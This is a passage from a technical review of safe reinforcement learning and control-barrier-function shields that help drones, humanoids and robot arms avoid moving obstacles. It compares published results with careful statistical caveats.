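A controlled comparison would keep the Button task and change only how the gremlins move. In one version, the gremlins would circle as usual. In another, each would stand still at a random point on its circle, with the same size, sensor readings and cost. Since a moving gremlin covers more floor over time than a still one, a third version could replace each gremlin with a fixed zone covering its whole path. If policies did equally well in the first and third versions, the extra space would be enough to explain the effect of motion. Repeating the test with a network that receives past readings would show how much of the difficulty comes from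 not knowing the gremlins' velocity.

Researchers could easily run this experiment, because the software lets users change how many objects there are and how they move, and it records the cost from each kind of hazard separately. But Ray and colleagues and Ji and colleagues published scores that combine these costs, so a cost of 32 on Button 1 could come mostly from gremlins, mostly from fixed zones or mostly from wrong buttons. Motion probably makes the task harder, especially for networks without memory, but these results can't show how much harder.

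### What a limit of 25 allows

With costs of 0 or 1 per step, a limit of 25 allows violations on 2.5% of an episode's steps on average. Those 25 steps could be one slow drive across a hazard zone or 25 separate bumps into gremlins. Lagrangian learning also does little to push the average cost below the limit, because the penalty weight falls whenever the average is under 25, and the policy can then go back to taking risks that earn reward.

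Training involves many more violations. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps each, so even a robot that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would have violated a constraint on 250,000 steps. They point out that standard methods of this kind have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a limit above zero is the wrong target when any violation would be catastrophic. They set the limit to zero and also counted the episodes with no violations. Each update of their algorithm, SB-TRPO, must aim for a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available near the current policy (75% in the main experiments). This leaves some room to improve reward, whereas CPO ignores reward during recovery.

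| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

*Newest results (2025): the Point robot on Goal 2 with a cost limit of zero, averaged over five training runs, from Wagner and colleagues.*

TRPO-Lagrangian had a violation in 21% of its episodes, even though its average cost of 17 would meet the usual limit of 25. To produce that average, the episodes with violations must have had an average cost of about 80. CPO had violations less often, but its negative reward means that the robot tended to move away from its targets.

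When the limit is zero, the penalty weight in Lagrangian methods can rise but never fall, because measured violations can't be negative. Results then depend heavily on the starting weight, since a low one may permit unsafe behaviour and a high one can leave the robot too cautious to do its task.

Raising the limit to 15 didn't help much either. On the easier tasks, the existing algorithms became less safe without gaining substantially more reward, and on the harder ones they gained a little reward but became clearly less safe.

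None of the algorithms came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, even though the hazards in these Goal tasks move only if the robot knocks them. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to violations being too rare to learn from easily, and partly to noise from estimating each update with a limited number of episodes. They recommend combining their algorithm with safeguards that operate while the robot is in use.

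## A drone trained among fixed obstacles and tested among moving ones

A more direct way to study the effect of motion is to train a policy only among fixed obstacles and then test it among moving ones. Azad, Huang and Li (2026) did this in *ClearNav* with a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. Their policy, also called ClearNav, reached its goal in 97.1% of simulated flights among fixed obstacles and 73.9% among moving ones. It performed well among slow obstacles but poorly among fast ones.

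This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system trained in and those it meets in use.

### Learning to slow down near obstacles

The drone carries one forward-facing depth camera, which measures the distance to objects within an 89-degree field of view. The policy also receives the drone's velocity and orientation, and a suggested velocity that points straight at the goal. Only the camera provides information about obstacles. Unlike the networks in the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, the policy is recurrent, so it can use information from earlier images. It outputs a thrust and a heading, and no shield checks them.

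During training, Azad and colleagues used their simulator's equations to calculate directly how changing each of the network's weights would change the total penalty for a flight. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead estimates which actions work better from many sampled runs. The policy still learns only from what the designers choose to penalise.

The baseline policy learned from an older set of penalties, which discourage flying towards a nearby obstacle but mostly ignore flying past one at high speed. ClearNav adds a penalty on any speed near an obstacle, whatever the direction:

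penalty = ‖v‖ × exp(−2 × max(0, d − δ))

Here ‖v‖ is the drone's speed, d is its current distance from the nearest surface in metres, and δ is the margin within which the penalty is at full strength. At 4 m/s, the penalty is 4 inside the margin, about 0.54 at one metre beyond it and about 0.07 at two metres. Near an obstacle, the drone can reduce the penalty only by slowing down or moving away.

The formula omits the obstacle's velocity. This doesn't matter among fixed obstacles, because the gap can't close faster than the drone flies. But if the drone hovers while an obstacle flies at it at 5 m/s, the penalty is zero until impact.

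ClearNav also has two terms that turn the camera towards where the drone is about to go and discourage it from flying sideways. Azad and colleagues attribute most collisions in clutter to flying in directions the camera doesn't cover. Looking ahead is a good rule when nothing else moves, because the drone can hit a fixed obstacle only by flying into it, but a moving obstacle can also come from the side or from behind.

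### Results among fixed and moving obstacles

The tests with fixed obstacles covered 18 scenarios with 5 to 80 obstacles each, in layouts that did not appear in training. Each policy made 128 flights per scenario. The main tests with moving obstacles covered 11 scenarios, in which obstacles drifted, crossed the arena, circled the goal, swung back and forth or moved as a swarm. Each policy made only 24 flights per scenario in these tests.

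| Test | Baseline | ClearNav |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, success | 90.3% | 97.1% |
| Fixed obstacles, collisions | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| Moving obstacles, success | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Moving obstacles, collisions | 36.0% | 26.1% |

*Average results over all scenarios, from Azad and colleagues. Some flights among fixed obstacles ran out of time.*

Among fixed obstacles, ClearNav did better than the baseline in 17 of the 18 scenarios and equally well in the other. It also flew about 50% faster, mostly because it had trained with a wider range of speeds. To isolate the effect of the speed penalty, Azad and colleagues added only the penalty to the baseline, then tested the baseline with and without it at the same commanded speeds in four of the scenarios. Collisions fell from 8.4% to 2.6% with the penalty, so it seems to help when obstacles stay still.

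The evidence for ClearNav is much weaker when the obstacles move. It did better than the baseline in seven scenarios, worse in three and equally well in one. Two equally good policies would differ at least this much by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.084), so the difference is not statistically significant. With 24 flights per scenario, one flight changes a scenario's success rate by about 4 percentage points.

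In five further scenarios that mixed fixed and moving obstacles, ClearNav's average success rate was 80.0%, compared with 71.7% for the other policy. But nearly all of that gain came from one scenario with circling obstacles, where success rose from 45.8% to 83.3%. The two policies had identical success rates in three of the other four scenarios.

The fixed and moving tests also differ in the number and arrangement of obstacles, so the fall from 97.1% to 73.9% doesn't measure the effect of motion alone. A somewhat fairer comparison uses only scenarios with ten obstacles.

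| Ten obstacles | Baseline | ClearNav |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Drifting at 0.5 m/s | 95.8% | 100% |
| Drifting at 2 m/s | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Crossing at 2 m/s | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Crossing at 5 m/s | 29.2% | 58.3% |

*Success rates in selected scenarios, from Azad and colleagues.*

Obstacles drifting at 0.5 m/s were no harder to avoid than fixed ones. Such an obstacle moves only about half a metre in the second or so that the drone takes to fly past it. The policies' performance dropped most when obstacles crossed the arena quickly.

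### Faster crossing traffic

Azad and colleagues also varied the speed of crossing obstacles while keeping their starting positions and directions the same. This comes closest to isolating the effect of speed. They ran this test on the baseline and on the variant with only the speed penalty added, not on the full ClearNav policy.

| Obstacle speed | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
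| Baseline | 83.3% | 79.2% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Speed penalty only | 95.8% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 70.8% | 33.3% |

*Success rates by obstacle speed, from Azad and colleagues. Every other flight ended in a collision.*

Both policies did far worse at 5 m/s than at 1 m/s, but the decline was uneven. The baseline's success rose from 12 of 24 flights (50.0%) at 3 m/s to 17 of 24 (70.8%) at 4 m/s. That could be chance, since a policy that succeeds half the time in the long run can easily score from 30% to 70% in 24 flights. Changing the speed also changes which obstacles are in the way when the drone arrives, and a faster obstacle may already have gone past.

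Across all five speeds, the baseline succeeded in 77 of 120 flights and the variant with the speed penalty in 75. The speed penalty had cut collisions with fixed obstacles by 70%, but it made no visible difference to the total here. ClearNav's better result at 5 m/s in the main tests may therefore come from its other changes, such as pointing the camera ahead, or from chance.

Another drone policy trained only among fixed obstacles shows a similar drop. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 96% success in fixed clutter at target speeds of 3 and 5 m/s. Among dense moving obstacles, the drone succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights. It failed mainly when obstacles approached from outside its sensor's field of view. The drone had a shield based on a barrier function, but the shield's formula uses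 only the drone's own velocity and treats the nearest surface as fixed. In real flights, the drone avoided an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s in all ten attempts, which fits ClearNav's good results with slow obstacles.

### When slowing down causes a collision

Azad and colleagues suggest that one reason the speed penalty might not carry over to moving obstacles is that the safe response to one approaching at 5 m/s may be to accelerate away. Whether the drone should slow down, speed up or turn depends on both its own velocity and the obstacle's.

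Fiorini and Shiller (1998), in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, introduced the velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities that would make an agent collide with an obstacle at some future time if both held their velocities constant. The method treats the agent as a point and enlarges the obstacle by the agent's radius. It then subtracts the obstacle's velocity from the agent's to get their relative velocity. If a line from the agent in the direction of the relative velocity hits the enlarged obstacle, the two will collide.

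For example, suppose a drone is flying east. An obstacle starts 4 metres east and 4 metres south of it and moves north at 2 m/s, so it crosses the drone's path 4 metres ahead after 2 seconds. Suppose also that the two collide if their centres come within 1 metre of each other. If the drone flies at v m/s, its velocity relative to the obstacle is v east and 2 south, and the smallest distance between them is

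|4v − 8| / √(v² + 4)

This is less than 1 metre for any speed between about 1.4 and 2.9 m/s, so those speeds belong to the velocity obstacle.

| Drone's speed | Smallest distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.8 m | The obstacle crosses first |
| 2 m/s | 0 m | Collision |
| 3 m/s | 1.1 m | The drone crosses first |

*A worked example of a velocity obstacle.*

A drone flying at 3 m/s would cross safely in front of the obstacle. If it slowed to 2 m/s because something was nearby, they would collide. Slowing down prevents a collision only if the drone drops below 1.4 m/s, which gives the obstacle time to pass.

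A fixed obstacle's velocity obstacle contains only velocities that point towards it, so hovering is always safe. The velocity obstacle of a moving obstacle is the same cone of directions shifted by the obstacle's velocity, so it can include a velocity of zero. Suppose an obstacle 4 metres from a hovering drone is coming straight at it at 5 m/s, with the same collision distance as before. If the drone keeps hovering, they will collide in 0.6 seconds. It can escape by moving sideways at about 1.3 m/s, provided it reaches that speed at once. But ClearNav's training penalised both speed near an obstacle and sideways flight, and never included a situation where the drone had to dodge like this.

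The penalty could take the obstacle's motion into account. In *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate when the drone and each obstacle would be closest and how far apart they would then be, assuming their relative velocity stays constant. The penalty is largest when that moment is near and the distance is small. For the hovering drone, the closest approach is 0.8 seconds away and the distance between centres would be zero, so the penalty is well above zero while the drone still has time to move.

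The obstacles' velocities are known in simulation, but a drone in flight has to estimate them. Mei and colleagues therefore feed their network the last 15 depth images and train it to predict the risk in each direction.

Velocity obstacles assume that the other mover keeps its velocity, so the agent has to recalculate them regularly. They also exclude velocities that would lead to a collision only in the distant future, even if the agent could change course in time. Fiorini and Shiller therefore suggest considering only imminent collisions. A later variant, reciprocal avoidance, assumes that the other mover will do its share of the avoiding.

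### Training among moving obstacles

In *NavRL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) combined training among moving obstacles with a shield based on velocity obstacles. Their drone's software matches objects from one camera image to the next and estimates their velocities. The policy receives the position, velocity and size of the nearest moving obstacles, and the drone's distance from fixed surfaces in many directions.

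Xu and colleagues trained the policy in a simulated area 50 metres square, with 350 fixed obstacles and at first 60 moving ones. They added 20 more moving obstacles whenever the policy's success rate passed 80%. The best success rate fell from 94.3% with 60 moving obstacles to 68.7% with 120, while the number of fixed ones stayed the same. The area also became more crowded, so motion alone may not explain the drop, but Xu and colleagues observed that moving obstacles were harder to learn to avoid than fixed ones. They kept the policy trained with 100 moving obstacles.

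The shield checks the velocity the policy proposes. If that velocity lies inside any velocity obstacle, the shield looks for the closest velocity outside all of them and within the drone's limits. In the crossing example, if the policy proposed 2.5 m/s and only the speed could change, a shield of this kind would raise it to about 2.9 m/s, because that is a smaller change than slowing to 1.4 m/s.

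| Obstacles | Policy alone | Policy with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.95 | 0.65 | 32% |
| Moving | 2.70 | 0.85 | 69% |
| Fixed and moving | 4.60 | 2.10 | 54% |

*Average collisions per run over 20 simulated runs, from Xu and colleagues.*

The shield helped most when all the obstacles were moving, but the drone still averaged 0.85 collisions per run. Xu and colleagues made these tests much harder than real surroundings, and in physical flights the drone avoided pedestrians who walked towards it. Still, the remaining collisions show that a shield of this kind can't guarantee safety. Its calculation depends on estimated velocities and on obstacles keeping to them, and a real drone can't change its velocity instantly. With many obstacles, the shield's simplified way of excluding velocities can also rule out safe ones.

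These results can't show how much ClearNav would gain from training among moving obstacles, because NavRL also receives velocity estimates and has a shield, and its tests count collisions per run instead of successful flights. Training with moving obstacles also doesn't prepare a policy for every kind of fixed clutter. When Zhang and colleagues tested NavRL in dense fixed clutter, it succeeded in 43% of flights at a target speed of 3 m/s and 5% at 5 m/s, both above the 2 m/s top speed Xu and colleagues had used in training. Zhang and colleagues think NavRL failed partly because its training scenes differed from the test scenes.

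Some collisions may be physically unavoidable. The drone in *TransNav* (2026) succeeded in all its flights among 60 fixed obstacles, but in only 60% of flights among 15 fixed and 15 moving ones, and in 40% among 20 of each. Most failures in the highly dynamic scenes happened because a fast obstacle left the drone too little time to change its velocity.

However, avoidance is still possible when obstacles move fast. In *OmniRisk* (2026), a policy designed for moving obstacles succeeded in 90% of simulated trials with six obstacles moving at 6 m/s, and in 84% at 10 m/s. A conventional planning method succeeded in 40% and 8% of the same trials. The scenes differ from ClearNav's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that better methods could prevent many collisions with obstacles faster than 5 m/s.

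### Seeing speed and using it

ClearNav's recurrent network could in principle infer an obstacle's motion from successive images. But in training, the view changed only because the drone moved, so the network didn't have to learn to recognise an obstacle's own motion. Experiments with robot arms suggest that training with moving objects doesn't always solve this problem.

In *SWEEP-Bench*, Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot policies adjust to the speed of objects on a conveyor belt. The 80 simulated tasks include picking objects up, pushing them and placing things on them. The robot arm has to handle these objects rather than avoid them, but it must judge their speed in much the same way to reach the right place at the right time. The policies are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Honda and colleagues trained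 them further on demonstrations of the tasks.

Two of these policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, also learned every task with the belt stopped. With only the current images as input, they did far better when the belt was stopped than when it was moving.

| Policy | Belt still | Belt moving |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.9% | 46.1% |
| Fast-WAM | 76.6% | 9.5% |

*Success rates on all 80 tasks, from Honda and colleagues. The results for the moving belt are averages over 13 speeds from 0.10 to 0.40 m/s.*

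Honda and colleagues trained a separate version of each policy for each condition, so their results, unlike ClearNav's, don't measure transfer from fixed to moving objects. The versions for the still belt also trained for about 1.8 times as many steps. The object started within reach on the still belt, and a few tasks differed in other ways. The gap therefore overstates the effect of motion alone by an unknown amount.

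Six of the eight policies that Honda and colleagues tested did best when the belt moved at intermediate speeds. Judging from a sample of failures, versions of these six that also received two earlier images acted before the object arrived in 48% of all episodes on the slowest belt, and after it had passed in 69% on the fastest. The policies seem to have learned timing that suited the average speed in the demonstrations.

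Adding the images from 0.1 and 0.2 seconds earlier raised Fast-WAM's success rate from 9.5% to 35.9%. But π0.5's fell from 46.1% to 40.5%, and four of the other policies barely improved or got worse. The three that clearly benefited had all learned from image sequences in their original training, though they also differed from the others in other ways. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) also found, in *NavRL++*, that a short history of observations helped by making a navigation policy less sensitive to delays and sensing errors.

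The images contained the speed information that π0.5 failed to use. A small separate program could estimate the belt's speed from two images taken 0.1 seconds apart, with an average error of 0.010 m/s. On a set of 20 tasks, giving π0.5 the true speed as an extra input raised its success rate by 34 percentage points, and the estimated speed helped nearly as much. On a real conveyor, π0.5 scored 31 out of 100 with earlier images alone, 66 with the estimated speed and 80 with the true speed.

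## A robot arm whose shield must follow a moving object

Many robot arms now run on large pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) policies, such as the π0.5 model from the conveyor experiments. These policies can complete a task while knocking over an unrelated object. A shield can prevent many of these collisions without retraining the policy, but if the object moves, the shield must track it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, built a robot-arm shield that follows a moving object. In simulation, it reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%, averaged over six patterns of motion. But its calculation leaves out the object's velocity, and they claim no guarantee for moving objects.

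### Limiting how fast a gap can close

The shield uses a control barrier function, a measure h of how safe the current state is. It is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a robot arm, h can simply be the gap between the arm and an object. The shield allows a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α, the gain, is a positive number that the designer chooses. With a gain of 1 per second, a gap of 0.10 metres may close at 0.10 m/s at most. When the gap has shrunk to 0.05 metres, the limit is 0.05 m/s. An arm that always approaches as fast as this rule allows has a gap of 0.10e⁻ᵗ metres after t seconds, which gets ever smaller but never reaches zero.

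If the policy's command u_policy breaks the rule, the shield looks for the closest command that obeys it:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²  subject to  rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Suppose the gap is 0.10 metres and the policy commands the arm to move towards the object at 0.30 m/s and sideways at 0.20 m/s. The shield cuts the speed towards the object to 0.10 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the policy's command already obeys the rule, the shield doesn't change it. This kind of optimisation, a quadratic program, is quick to solve, and Agarwal and Raghunathan's takes about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

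A formula for h doesn't by itself make a robot safe. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes a candidate barrier function from a valid one, for which some command within the robot's physical limits obeys the rule in every state that is safe according to h. The gap to a wall is often only a candidate. For example, when the corridor robot is half a metre from the wall and travelling at 2 m/s, the gap is still positive but the robot can no longer stop in time. A lower gain makes the robot slow down earlier, which makes the rule easier to obey, but the robot may then stay away from objects it could safely approach.

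### Adding the object's own motion

Around a fixed object, the gap changes only when the arm moves. Around a moving one, the rule needs another term:

(∂h/∂x) · u + ∂h/∂t ≥ −αh

Here x is the arm's position and u its velocity. The arm changes the gap at a rate of (∂h/∂x) · u, and the object changes it at a rate of ∂h/∂t. If the object approaches at 0.05 m/s, then ∂h/∂t is −0.05 m/s, which accounts for half of the permitted 0.10 m/s.

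| Object's motion | What the arm may do |
|---|---|
| Still | Approach at up to 0.10 m/s |
| Approaching at 0.05 m/s | Approach at up to 0.05 m/s |
| Approaching at 0.15 m/s | Retreat at 0.05 m/s or faster |
| Moving away at 0.05 m/s | Approach at up to 0.15 m/s |

*A worked example with a gap of 0.10 metres and a gain of 1 per second.*

Suppose a shield leaves out this term while the object keeps approaching at 0.05 m/s and the policy keeps pushing the arm forward. The shield slows the arm as the gap shrinks but never makes it back away. The gap after t seconds is 0.15e⁻ᵗ − 0.05 metres, so the arm and object touch after about 1.1 seconds. A shield with the term would stop the arm after about 0.7 seconds and then make it retreat.

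Kim calls ∂h/∂t a "virtual drift" that the robot can't control. Safety therefore depends on assumptions about the surroundings, such as a top speed for the object, and on whether the robot can move fast enough to compensate. Kim also points out that some published demonstrations use a robot model that stops the moment its commanded velocity is zero. Around fixed objects, a simple rule against entering an occupied space would protect such a robot just as well. Success in a test like that is weak evidence that a shield will work around moving objects.

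To account for the object's motion, a shield needs an estimate of the object's velocity, which may be wrong or out of date. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) adds a safety margin for the largest possible error in predicting the object's motion. The guarantee holds only if the bound on that error is correct.

### Covering more of the arm

Agarwal and Raghunathan built on AEGIS, a shield that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*. At the start of a task, AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and AEGIS uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it. A barrier function then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's hand, away from the first.

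Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. The π0.5 policy avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes without AEGIS and in 68.9% with it. The remaining collisions came mostly from errors in identifying or locating the obstacle, though parts of the arm that AEGIS doesn't guard may also have hit things. Hu and colleagues left fast-moving obstacles and protection for the whole arm to future work.

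*Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) presents OSCBF, which covers the whole arm with 21 spheres. It can also filter joint torques instead of the commanded velocity, which matters in fast movements because a shield may output a safe velocity that the motors aren't strong enough to reach in time. With many barriers and limited motors, there may be no command that satisfies every constraint. OSCBF then allows violations but penalizes them heavily. Morton and Pavone say this enforces safety in most cases but doesn't guarantee it.

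Agarwal and Raghunathan's shield places five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm, leaving the elbow and upper arm unguarded. Each ellipsoid has an imaginary plane touching it, and h is the distance from that plane to the object's ellipsoid. If h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids, so they can't overlap. At each step, the optimisation adjusts the arm's command and the angles of the planes together, subject to one rule for each ellipsoid on the arm.

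Guarding more of the arm reduces collisions even when the object stays still. On SafeLIBERO, the same system had a collision in 31.31% of episodes when it guarded only the hand and in 25.19% when it guarded all five parts. But the arm often avoided a collision without finishing its task. This happened in 21.94% of episodes with all five parts guarded, compared with 1.50% for the policy without a shield.

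### Tracking without measuring speed

The shield finds the object and fits its ellipsoid once, at the start. After that, it follows the object by optical flow, a way of matching small patches of one camera image to the next. The shield picks a grid of points near the object's centre and measures how far each has moved since the start. It shifts the ellipsoid according to the median of these movements, so a few bad matches have little effect. If a shift is implausibly large, or the image no longer looks enough like the original object, the shield keeps the last accepted position and searches for the object nearby.

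The ellipsoid's shape, orientation and height never change, so tracking works best for an object that slides across a table. It could go wrong if someone tipped the object over or lifted it.

The shield filters 20 commands a second but updates the object's position only four times a second. Between updates, it treats the object as fixed. Its rule has no term for the object's velocity, so it can't account for where the object is going.

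Agarwal and Raghunathan list what a proof of safety would require, including a fixed object, exact measurements and a rule that the arm can always obey. Their shield doesn't meet these conditions, and they treat its reduction in collisions only as a test result. If no command satisfies all five rules, the shield has no fallback manoeuvre and lets the policy's original command through, so it can stop protecting the arm in the hardest situations.

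At the speed used in the experiments, though, the missing velocity term may not have mattered much. The objects moved at 50 mm/s and the gain was 10 per second. For an object heading straight at the arm, leaving out the velocity has the same effect as treating the gap as 5 mm wider than it is (50 divided by 10). The object also moved about 12 mm between updates. But the shield's estimate of the object's position was off by nearly 50 mm, mostly because of errors in the initial fit, so locating the object was probably the larger problem. At 1 m/s and the same gain, leaving out the velocity would be equivalent to overestimating the gap by 100 mm.

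### Results with moving objects

The moving-object tests reuse scenes from SafeLIBERO. The object stayed still, circled, moved back and forth, or moved 50, 150 or 300 mm in one direction and stopped. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran 624 episodes for each kind of motion. They also tested AEGIS, which kept its original estimate of the object's position, and OSCBF, which received updated estimates.

| Object's motion | No shield | AEGIS | OSCBF | Five-ellipsoid shield |
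|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 83.49% | 22.76% | 57.85% | 21.15% |
| Circling, 25 mm radius | 78.85% | 38.14% | 59.94% | 33.65% |
| 50 mm one way | 72.76% | 42.47% | 57.69% | 25.32% |
| 150 mm one way | 53.04% | 40.22% | 41.83% | 24.52% |
| 300 mm one way | 45.99% | 29.17% | 31.73% | 22.44% |
| Shuttling over 300 mm | 59.62% | 41.67% | 44.71% | 36.54% |
| Average | 65.62% | 35.74% | 48.96% | 27.27% |

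*Share of episodes with a collision, from Agarwal and Raghunathan.*

Without a shield, the arm collided most often when the object stayed still, probably because the designers of SafeLIBERO had deliberately put the obstacles in its way. An object that moved off in one direction usually cleared the arm's path, and the further it went, the fewer the collisions. The arm hit an object that moved back and forth over the same 300 mm more often than one that moved away and didn't return. Motion can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on where the object starts and where it goes.

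The shield was still less effective when the object moved. It prevented about 75% of collisions with the stationary object, 51% with the object that moved 300 mm and 39% with the shuttling one. The problem of relying on an old position is clearer with AEGIS, whose collision rate rose from 22.76% to 42.47% when the object moved just 50 mm, even though the arm without a shield did better than before.

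The shield made little difference to how often the arm completed its task (62.93% without it and 61.38% with it, on average), but it raised the share of episodes in which the arm completed the task without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%. AEGIS reached 44.90%, and the difference between the two shields was not statistically significant.

OSCBF's poor results are weak evidence about filtering torques, because its spheres do not reach the open fingertips and Agarwal and Raghunathan used its published settings without tuning them. When they surrounded the object with a sphere instead of a fitted ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300 mm test fell to 25.80%, which was not significantly different from their own shield's.

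### What counts as a collision

These tests count a collision whenever the object ends up more than about 1 mm from where the simulator's script should have put it, even if the arm never touches it. A rule based only on contact with the arm would miss some real damage, such as when the arm pushes a bowl into a bottle. But the 1 mm rule also counts a light nudge the same as a blow that sends the object across the table.

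If only episodes in which the arm touched the object count as collisions, the average collision rate falls from 53.85% without a shield to 13.17% with one. This is a 76% reduction, compared with 58% under the 1 mm rule. The four systems rank in the same order under both rules. On the original SafeLIBERO tests with still objects, the remaining collisions were also milder. The median displacement was 147.7 mm without a shield and 32.5 mm when the shield guarded all five parts of the arm.

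For a moving object, the rule measures how far the object is from its scripted position at each moment. If it measured from the starting position, every moving object would soon count as hit, even if the arm never came near it.

### When the estimate is out of date

Agarwal and Raghunathan used the 300 mm test to measure how much protection the shield loses at each stage of estimating the object's position.

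| What the shield uses | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No shield | 45.99% |
| Position frozen at the start | 30.29% |
| Repeated detection | 30.13% |
| Optical flow | 22.44% |
| Detected shape and true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape and true motion | 18.43% |

*Collision rates when the object moved 300 mm, from Agarwal and Raghunathan.*

The first two versions of the shield in the table described the object to the detector differently from the version with optical flow, so tracking may not explain all of the fall from 30.29% to 22.44%. But another test gives good evidence that tracking itself prevented collisions, because it used the same description throughout and changed only how often the shield updated the position. With at least one update a second, collisions stayed between 22.76% and 24.84%. They rose to 28.37% with an update every two seconds and to 29.97% with one every four seconds,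 about the same as with a frozen position.

Running the detector repeatedly did not help, because the shield accepted a new detection only if it was within 50 mm of the last accepted position. Once the object had moved further than that, the shield rejected even correct detections. In most episodes it accepted no updates. Repeated detection also increased collisions with a still object by 8.81 percentage points, because the fitted shape changed from one detection to the next.

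Even with exact information about the object, the arm collided in 18.43% of episodes. The unguarded parts of the arm may account for some of these collisions. The shield also uses the command to the hand to predict how the forearm will move, and that prediction is only approximate.

Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested still objects, shifting each one after the shield had fitted its ellipsoid. The shield kept 82.1% of its reduction in collisions after a 25 mm shift, but only 27.6% after a 50 mm shift. When they left the object in place and shifted the ellipsoid by 50 mm instead, the shield kept 72.6%. The position error was the same in both 50 mm tests, so its size alone doesn't determine how much protection is lost. Moving the object also changes how the arm has to get past it.

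A frozen estimate came closer to matching tracking in the 300 mm test, where it achieved about two-thirds of tracking's reduction. In that test, the estimate was roughly right at the start of the episode, and the object had often moved out of the way by the time the estimate was badly wrong.

### A trial on a physical arm

Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested the shield on an SO-101, a small tabletop robot arm. The arm had to complete tasks such as putting a sugar cube in a cup while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. It touched the bottle or box in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the shield and 13 without it.

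If the shield had no effect and the episodes were independent, a difference in contacts this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But the trial included only four tasks, and a person can't carry an object with exactly the same path and speed each time. The trial shows that the system can work outside a simulator, but gives only a rough idea of how much it helps.

### Learning to do without the shield

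A shield needs accurate information whenever it is running. Some researchers instead use a barrier function during training and then run the policy without a shield. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) showed in *CBF-RL* why it matters how the policy learns from the barrier. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among fixed obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Shield on in the test | Shield off in the test |
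|---|---|---|
| Shield corrects actions | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Shield corrects actions, with a penalty for needing correction | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

*Success rates among fixed obstacles, from Yang and colleagues.*

When the shield corrected unsafe actions without a penalty, nothing in training discouraged the policy from proposing them. With the shield off, the policy then did worse than one trained with no safety method. Penalizing the policy whenever the shield stepped in solved most of this problem. Training with the penalty alone worked almost as well when the shield was off, but the robot had more collisions during training.

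Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DODGER* that correcting actions during training also gives the policy little practice at recovering from its own mistakes around moving obstacles, because it mostly encounters situations that the shield leads it into. In DODGER, the simulated robot always carries out the policy's own action, even if it is unsafe. The training program still calculates what a shield would have done and penalises the policy according to how different its action was. Breaking the barrier's rule also reduces the policy's expected future rewards by up to a quarter at each step, while penalties for collisions are not reduced.

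### A barrier based on relative velocity

DODGER steers a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, by choosing how it should accelerate and turn. A separate program that Park and colleagues had trained earlier does the walking. Acceleration changes the robot's distance from a person only after it has changed the robot's velocity, so a barrier based purely on distance reacts a step too late. DODGER's barrier includes the velocity directly. In simplified notation, it is

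h = k₁d + k₂(d/v)s² − c

Here c is the speed at which the robot and the obstacle approach each other, s is their relative sideways speed, and v is their total relative speed. The distance measure d is zero when they touch, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The robot may therefore approach faster when the obstacle is further away or when the two are moving past each other instead of head-on.

For example, let both constants be 0.5 and d be 2 metres. If the robot and a person are closing head-on at 1.2 m/s, h is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which counts as unsafe. Adding a relative sideways speed of 0.9 m/s raises h to 1 + 0.54 − 1.2 = 0.34, which counts as safe.

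Park, Kim and Panagou (2025) developed this formula in *Beyond Collision Cones* because barriers based on velocity obstacles depend only on the direction of the relative velocity, so they may leave the robot with no permitted command in a crowded scene.

### DODGER's results

Park and colleagues compared DODGER with two versions of CBF-RL, both of which carry out the shield's corrected actions during training. One version adds up the penalties for all nearby obstacles, while CBF-RL-Min uses only the penalty for the obstacle with the largest constraint violation. The simulated humanoid had to reach a goal among up to 20 moving obstacles, and training counted as successful once the policy reached the goal in at least 95% of test episodes.

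| Top obstacle speed | DODGER | CBF-RL-Min | CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
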